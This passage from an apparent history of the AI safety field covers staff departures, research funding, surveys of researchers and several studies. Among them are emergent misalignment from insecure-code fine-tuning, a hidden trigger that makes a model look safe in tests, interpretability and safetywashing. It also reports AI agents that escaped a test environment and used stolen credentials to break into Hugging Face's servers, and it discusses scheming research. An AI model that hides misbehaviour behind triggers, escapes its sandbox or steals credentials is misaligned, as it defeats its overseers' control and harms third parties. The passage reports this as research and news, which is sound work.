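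By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and several people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share.

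Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which, as VentureBeat noted, included many members of OpenAI's board. Leike moved to Anthropic to do similar work.

A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was appropriate. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and about 16 were left by August 2024. His count is rough, and some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

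### How much of the field works on safety

Companies rarely disclose how much of their staff or computing power goes to safety, so the best figures are for papers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. Of these, 2,874 (2.8%) were purely about safety. Including another 609 that mixed safety with ethics raises the share to 3.4%.

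These figures are close to Hendrycks's estimate of 2% for NeurIPS in 2021, but they cover six years in which output grew. Safety and ethics papers together rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, though the conferences grew too. Companies also publish much of their safety research outside conferences.

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety. That is many times the dozen or so at MIRI and FHI around 2010, but still far fewer than the number building AI.

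Money has grown as well. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Training a single frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

Students are no longer hard to find. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. She compared academics' earlier attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

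### Emergent misalignment

A discovery from early 2025 is an example of the safety results that machine-learning researchers now take up. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They noticed that one model, which had learned to write insecure code, also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming.

They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant wrote code with a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker read a database, and did not mention the flaw. The examples contained no hostile remarks and no opinions about people or AI. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

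The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, many times each. They asked, for instance, what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what it thought about humans and AIs. In another prompt, a user said they were bored. The model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders, or gave the bored user dangerous advice.

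A separate copy of GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values and on whether it made sense. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for human values. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The researchers had picked the eight questions partly because they drew out interesting answers. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

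To find the cause, they trained other versions of the model on different data:

| Training data | Explanation it tested | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 pieces of insecure code | – | 20% |
| 6,000 pieces of secure code | any fine-tuning on code has this effect | none |
| the same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a security class | insecure code is harmful in itself | almost none |
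| conversations in which the assistant complies with some harmful requests | the model has merely lost its habit of refusing | far fewer than with insecure code |

The security-class version is the most informative because its answers contained the same code as the main version's, and only the users' requests differed. So the broad change seems to have come from training the model to harm users by giving them insecure code they had not asked for. The model trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, whereas the one trained to comply with such requests often did not.

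In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request, and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A company that tested this model without knowing the marker would almost certainly have judged it safe.

### Why machine-learning researchers took it up

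The experiment was easy to repeat because the researchers published their data and anyone could pay OpenAI to fine-tune the same model. Asking each of the eight questions 100 times should produce about 160 misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model and almost none from the original. A sceptic could check within days whether the effect was real, but had no comparable way to test timeless decision theory.

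Other teams soon extended this work. In June 2025 one group produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Up to 40% of its models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a network with half a billion weights, small enough for a student's computer. ICML accepted the original paper that year, and *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026, which reported misaligned answers at rates as high as 50% in the most capable models.

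The controls also followed a familiar method, since comparing secure with insecure code, or a classroom request with an ordinary one, is much like removing one of AlexNet's layers to see what it contributes. People could find the result interesting without believing in an intelligence explosion. It also mattered to companies, because they let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer might cause this kind of damage by accident.

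It helped that Betley and his colleagues were showing that a failure exists, which takes only one convincing example. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. No number of successful tests can prove that a failure is impossible, so the field's usual methods are much better suited to finding failures than to certifying that a system has none.

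The experiment is less informative about the original fear of losing control. The fine-tuned model did not pursue a plan, and its behaviour was inconsistent. Most of its answers were harmless, and the bad ones often read like a film villain's lines. The researchers had also given it bad training data deliberately. But the experiment showed for the first time that changing one narrow habit can also change a model's general attitude towards people.

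### Interpretability

OpenAI researchers later looked inside such models for the cause. They found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger after the bad fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, this pattern had been strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made such answers less frequent. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

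Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, has become a second area of research that interests both safety and mainstream researchers. Safety researchers hope it will expose a model that behaves well only in tests. Other researchers are curious about how networks work. Ali Rahimi had complained in 2017 that the field didn't know.

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder. At any moment, a layer of a language model contains thousands of numbers, and each of them takes part in representing many unrelated ideas. The tool learns a long list of directions, d, and describes the layer's activity, x, as a sum of a few of them:

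x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each f is the strength of one direction and is usually zero. Training adjusts the list to reduce

loss = (error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (sum of all the strengths)

The second term penalises using many directions at once, which makes each direction more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to one of its Claude models and found millions of such directions. One was active when the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in text or pictures. When the researchers held its strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

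This was striking evidence that some of the directions were meaningful, but it did not show that sparse autoencoders would be useful for safety. In March 2025 a DeepMind team tested whether they helped to recognise harmful requests. A much simpler method, which fitted a single linear formula to the layer's raw numbers, did better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The ImageNet contest had similarly shown, on a larger scale, that hand-designed features performed worse than a competing method. Transformer reports that DeepMind later pulled back from some of its other interpretability work too.

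Working on the same subject has not always brought the two groups closer. Some researchers in language processing complain that safety-minded newcomers ignore the main conferences and reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who is also a safety researcher, has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave some unflattering reasons for academics to join in: "there is free pizza," students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

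### Safety scores that rise with capability

Once safety had benchmarks, people could improve the scores without improving safety itself, as they can with any benchmark. "Safetywashing", a 2024 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, examined this problem by looking at how closely safety scores follow models' general capabilities.

They started with dozens of language models and their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. These scores tend to rise together, so a single number can summarise them fairly well. The researchers calculated this number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

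They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models are in the same order on both lists except for two swapped neighbours, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

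The correlation with capability was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for a benchmark of how well people would like a chatbot's answers. It was also high for tests of moral knowledge. Measures of bias, flattering the user and resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards mostly did not rise with capability. The correlation was about −0.9 for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, which counts a model as safer if it knows less.

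A safety score can reward capability by accident. If one model assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 90% of the time, and another assigns 60% and is right 60% of the time, both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. But the Brier score, a popular measure of confidence for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, purely because the first answers more questions correctly. A measure that only compares stated confidence with accuracy gives both a perfect 0, and it had little correlation with capability.

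The researchers concluded that safety work should concentrate on problems that scaling will not fix, and that developers of new safety benchmarks should report how closely scores correlate with capability. This is good advice for directing limited effort, but a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off. The correlation may also change over time. When Evans, Hilton and a colleague introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

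Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a test of honesty. MASK first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by having it play a company's spokesperson. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so a model gets no credit for knowing more facts. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. The result supports the complaint about older tests, several of which had treated knowledge as honesty.

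### The split between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers had also criticised mainstream machine learning for ignoring harm. They work mainly on injustice in systems already in use, such as face-recognition software that makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women. But many of them think that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice rarely include specific changes an engineer could make.

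Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, which they labelled as safety, ethics or mixed based on the terms in each. They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers and linked those who had co-written one.

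In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were among safety researchers or among ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with the 21.5% expected if the "safety" and "ethics" labels had been assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two sides, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But randomly shuffling the labels still gave 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics. About half of the researchers in the network had also used terms from both fields, so the split, though real, is less complete than the headline figure suggests.

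The study also cannot show how separate safety researchers remain from the people who build AI, because it included only papers on safety or ethics. If anything, the 2,874 safety papers at these conferences suggest that safety has become part of mainstream machine learning.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers. They broadly agreed that studies of human subjects were valuable, but technical researchers valued them less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the wider community may be more divided.

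### An outside study of the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge, in work that first appeared in 2023. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and establishing what is true had become parts of one process. A student might meet the idea of existential risk on a forum, get career advice from a group that shares the concern, win a prize judged by people who share it, and then publish research that the next student reads.

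Bo and colleagues cite the study among works criticising the safety community's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These critics say the ties have made the community too uniform and kept outsiders out. The description fits much of the field's history, since MIRI, FHI and their main funders all knew one another. Machine-learning researchers also trained, funded and reviewed one another while they were dismissing deep learning. A closed community can still be right about a danger, so the study is a reason for outsiders to check the safety community's claims, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

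### Why safety researchers publish on forums

Many safety researchers still make such checks harder by publishing first, or only, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They often do this because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend several months writing a paper.

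David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, heard other explanations from safety researchers outside universities in 2023. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first explanation is the most worrying, because people who already agree are the least likely to notice a shared mistake.

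Mainstream researchers have moved somewhat in the same direction. They post papers online before any review, and the important ones are already well known by the time of the conference. Some reviewers now have chatbots write their reviews. So safety researchers gave up less by avoiding conferences than they would have in 2012, when a paper at NIPS was the main way to get noticed. Still, a forum post reaches few people who don't already read the forum. Krueger has also warned that some of LessWrong's unsupported claims make established academics think its users are very confident and know very little.

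Transformer cites researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, may repeat a mistake from the 1970s. Scientists who taught sign language to apes wanted them to succeed, and read too much into a few impressive exchanges. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, but point out that a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected such behaviour, wrote most of the papers claiming to find it.

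Independent checks would help, but none of the ten alignment papers Navaie read cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine did discuss their limitations properly. Ten papers read by one person are limited evidence, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure also counts against new papers, because others may not have had time to replicate them. Emergent misalignment, for example, would have failed it in February 2025 but passed by that summer.

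### What companies let out

The companies also review their researchers' work before it is published. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to get through review. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

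Outside evaluators are one remedy. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it let independent experts test its systems before release and how it protected employees who raised concerns. Both questions came up again in 2026 in a dispute over three dismissals.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

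On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak and Balesni were also known for a 2025 paper, written with people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

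OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's newest model to the press, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

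Each also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

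OpenAI rejected this version on 9 October. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, agreed with them that the industry should keep its models open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

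Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of any violation. Both could be partly true, since a company with valuable secrets needs rules about information, and someone whose job is to inform an outside investigator may break one in good faith. But the company writes the rules, decides whether an employee has broken them and chooses how much to explain. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

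Hardly any of this could have happened to MIRI's researchers, who depended on donors and had no access to anyone's models. Korbak had such access until a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

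## 2016–2026: what researchers said about the risk, and why some changed their minds

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had taken jobs in safety, so their beliefs are a poor guide to what other builders of AI think. Since 2016, several people have asked machine-learning researchers about the risk. The researchers' answers help distinguish between five explanations for why so few of them paid attention to the early warnings.

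### Five explanations

More than one of the explanations can be true, but each leads to a different expectation:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI seemed distant | concern rises when researchers' forecasts get shorter, even without new arguments |
| The safety work did not bear on deep learning | researchers accept that there is a problem but don't want to work on it until it shows up in systems they use |
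| Researchers did not know the arguments | few can explain them, and hearing them changes minds |
| Careers, money and enjoyment of the work discouraged doubt | people whose jobs depend on AI worry least, or worry and carry on |
| The advocates' manner and associations put people off | the same argument does better when an established machine-learning researcher makes it |

Safety advocates have a reason to prefer the explanation that researchers didn't know the arguments, because it suggests that anyone who heard them would be convinced. The researchers who ignored safety work look more sensible if they did so because powerful AI seemed distant, so they have a reason to prefer that explanation.

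### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. It asks researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks how likely it is that the long-run effect on humanity will be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
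| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which such machines are as likely as not | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

In 2016, the typical survey respondent already gave a 5% chance of something like extinction, though people at conferences still politely avoided the subject. At least among those who answered, the usual view was that the danger was possible.

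How far away the forecast date was doesn't seem to fully explain why support for safety research grew. Support rose most between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date hardly changed, though it was six years nearer by 2022. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but support rose by only one point.

AI Impacts also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a system will push whatever its objective leaves out to extreme values. In 2016, about 70% of those who answered called this at least a moderately important problem, yet 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. By 2022, the share who thought it less valuable had fallen to about 40%. These answers would make sense if researchers accepted the problem but either saw no useful way to work on it or thought it could wait.

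These probabilities are rough estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites two more results from the 2022 survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since it covers only one of the possible causes. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably mattered too, so the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

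### What researchers thought the advocates had misunderstood

The 2016 survey also asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were "due to misunderstandings of AI research", and what the main misunderstandings were. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reported the answers in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (2017). Of the 118 people who answered the first part, most thought that misunderstandings were largely to blame, and 74 also described the misunderstandings.

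Grace sorted the explanations into groups and thought the three main ones amounted to one view. In this view, the public saw a few impressive demonstrations and assumed that machines could do much more, but the demonstrations were a large part of what machines could do. Small variations on a task often defeated the machines, and every task needed a very exact description. Even a machine that could function in the world as well as a rat seemed wildly ambitious, and nobody knew how to build general intelligence.

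The researchers brought up distance in their own words, which is good evidence that it mattered. Grace took it seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. Progress has since been much faster than most of these respondents would have guessed. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

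Grace also suspected that the researchers had misjudged what the disagreement was about. Her impression was that AI researchers often think nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Many safety advocates expected it much later but thought that preparing for it would take just as long, as Muehlhauser had argued in 2012. If Grace was right, part of the dispute over dates was about how early to start preparing.

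A few answers were about unemployment, or about AI ruling or fighting people. Grace was less inclined to defer to AI researchers on these topics, since they have no special expertise in how technology affects society. The question was also so broad that someone complaining about misunderstandings could have meant Russell's mathematics or a newspaper article about killer robots.

### Gates's interviews

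Early in 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. In the interviews, Gates could explain two standard arguments and hear the replies, which a survey doesn't allow. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

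About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build a generally capable AI, though their estimates of when ranged from a few decades to more than 200 years away. They were split on whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected an argument often said that developers would solve the problem it described in the normal course of their work, would catch it in testing, or would not choose an objective that caused it. LeCun had said much the same in 2016. People can give reasonable answers like these even if they have never thought about the problem before.

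By early 2022, about 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, though many of them knew little more than its name. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. The others tended to say that alignment was not their problem or their field, or that they would first need to see examples in current systems. These answers fit the explanation that safety work was not relevant to what researchers were building. Gates also found that the researchers preferred technical material written by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. This preference is partly about style, but technical papers also contain claims that researchers can check.

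About half of those who answered a follow-up several months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some may have said so out of politeness, because they were answering the person who had interviewed them. Still, an hour's conversation seems to have influenced a good number of people, which suggests that some of them had not considered the arguments carefully before.

### Field's survey

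The newest survey to test several of these explanations together is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which Severin Field carried out during an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. The respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship.

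Field used transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews to find the most common objections, with some help from Claude, and turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
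| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Judging from the decimals, only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry rated these statements. Academics and people in industry differed by 0.3 points on whether the risks are overstated, which could easily be chance. Both groups differed much more from the safety researchers.

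Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can believe that a risk deserves attention and that newspapers exaggerate it, or may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than of a machine out of control. Agreeing that the risk matters therefore commits a researcher to little.

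The view that AGI was too far away to worry about was still common, with 42% agreeing. People who agreed were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was 0.33, which means that beliefs about distance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent likely to develop drives of its own. This resembles the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012. By 2016 he had concluded that the distinction did not explain why experts were unconcerned, but in Field's data the respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to be less concerned.

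### Whether ignorance was the cause

Field also asked how familiar respondents were with several terms. He counted people as unfamiliar if they had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
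| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Respondents who were less familiar with safety research were also less worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

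Not knowing a term is weak evidence of not knowing the idea. The last line of the table shows that 43% of machine-learning experts barely knew the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. Anyone who trains a neural network does roughly this. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most had at best heard of the term for the idea.

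Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about AI read about it. The safety researchers, who were both familiar and worried, would produce some correlation by themselves.

Field tested this more directly by giving each respondent one of four passages, chosen at random, and asking them to rate the statements again after reading it. One passage was by Russell, one was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and one was a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages about extinction did not clearly raise it more than the magazine article did.

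If ignorance alone explained the neglect, a good explanation should have had a visible effect. But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Gates's results suggest that a long conversation does more, perhaps because the researcher can object and get an answer.

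Respondents rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. This is weak evidence that it matters who makes an argument, although Russell's argument also differed from the others. One respondent compared forecasts that extrapolate from growing computing power to the books of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whom the chairs of the AAAI panel had named 15 years earlier, in 2009.

### Who did not answer

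In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But about 85% of the researchers contacted never replied. If 40% of respondents held this view, the share among everyone contacted could range from 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the low response rate matters more than the usual margin of error. People worried about AI risk may have been more likely to reply, and so may people annoyed by the subject.

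Hardly any of this evidence is about engineers at the leading AI companies. Field's 18 industry respondents could have worked at any company that uses machine learning. AI Impacts sampled people who publish at conferences, which engineers at the leading companies do less and less.

Surveys are also a poor way to find out whether careers and money affected researchers' judgement. Few respondents would say they dismissed a danger because they liked their work, and someone whose interests had shaped their beliefs might not know it. The best evidence comes from the few researchers who later changed their minds and tried to explain why they had not done so sooner.

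### Professors begin to worry, 2020–2022

The student from Bengio's laboratory who had met with polite indifference in 2016 became a professor a few years later. He recalls that interest in alignment surged in 2020, when language models like GPT-3 gave it commercial value. Within a few years, he says, the usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem, but not one that could end humanity.

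At an intermediate stage, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation half a dozen times at every conference, and it reminded him of what people had said about deep learning in its early days. He had always been surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it raises the kind of fundamental questions that scientists usually enjoy. They took it up when it was useful, which strongly supports the view that the early work had seemed irrelevant to what they were building.

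From 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began to tell him that they were seriously worried about human extinction, and asked him what to do. Some cautiously dropped hints to see how he would react. They evidently thought that admitting the worry could still harm their reputation, some eight years after *Superintelligence*.

He was well known for his views, so worried colleagues were more likely than others to seek him out. The AI Impacts median stayed at 5% over this period, but a median can stay the same even if a sizeable minority becomes far more worried, because it depends only on the middle response. Most of these conversations took place before ChatGPT was released, so its success cannot have caused them.

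### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. Soon afterwards he estimated that they were 5 to 20 years away, without much confidence.

One reason was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a sign of real understanding. Another was that the largest language models contained far more facts than any one person knows, though they had only around a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the algorithm for training them might be better at learning than whatever the brain uses.

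His other reason was that digital networks can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a network can each train on different data, compute how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy learns from all the data. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight has the same function in each. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which carry much less information.

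None of this came from the safety community. Hinton had already agreed in 2015 that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, but he took comfort in thinking that AI smarter than people was far off. When he came to expect it sooner, he had no other reason to be calm. The long timeline had been the main thing keeping him from acting on the risk, though his remark to Bostrom shows that the appeal of discovery also played a part. In 2023 he said that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

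Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might be a few years or decades away. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Bengio must have known the arguments, because he had debated them with his own student in 2014 and had been aware of Russell's for years. He later gave an explanation that surveys rarely record. He said it is very hard for someone's ego to accept that decades of their work might be dangerous to humanity, and that he had probably not wanted to think about it too much. He said concern for his children and grandson eventually outweighed this reluctance.

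This is the most direct evidence that enjoyment of the work discouraged doubt, and it is believable because it is unflattering to him. But it is a single memory, and by then he had a new position to defend. He changed his mind only after the systems had improved a great deal, so the reluctance he describes had at least some basis in a forecast that seemed reasonable.

### The 2023 statement and its opponents

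In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, run by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A former student from Bengio's laboratory had started the effort because he thought the taboo on discussing the risk was holding back awareness of it. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and several hundred others signed the statement.

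The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had gathered signatures by asking for "robust and beneficial" AI. This statement contained the word "extinction", so its signatures are much better evidence of what the signers believed. They are weak evidence of what the signers would do, because the statement proposed nothing in particular. The heads of three companies signed it and went on building larger models.

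Yann LeCun did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, but the three now disagreed about its dangers. Field notes that LeCun considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero. LeCun argued that language models learn too little about the physical world from text and cannot really plan, and that in these respects they were less intelligent than a house cat. He expected human-level AI to need a different design, with objectives that engineers could control.

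Andrew Ng also remained unconvinced. After asking people who were worried, he said he still could not see how AI would cause extinction. He suspected large companies of encouraging the fear to get rules that would burden smaller competitors. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". In their view, even a very capable invention takes decades to spread through the economy, which gives institutions time to adapt.

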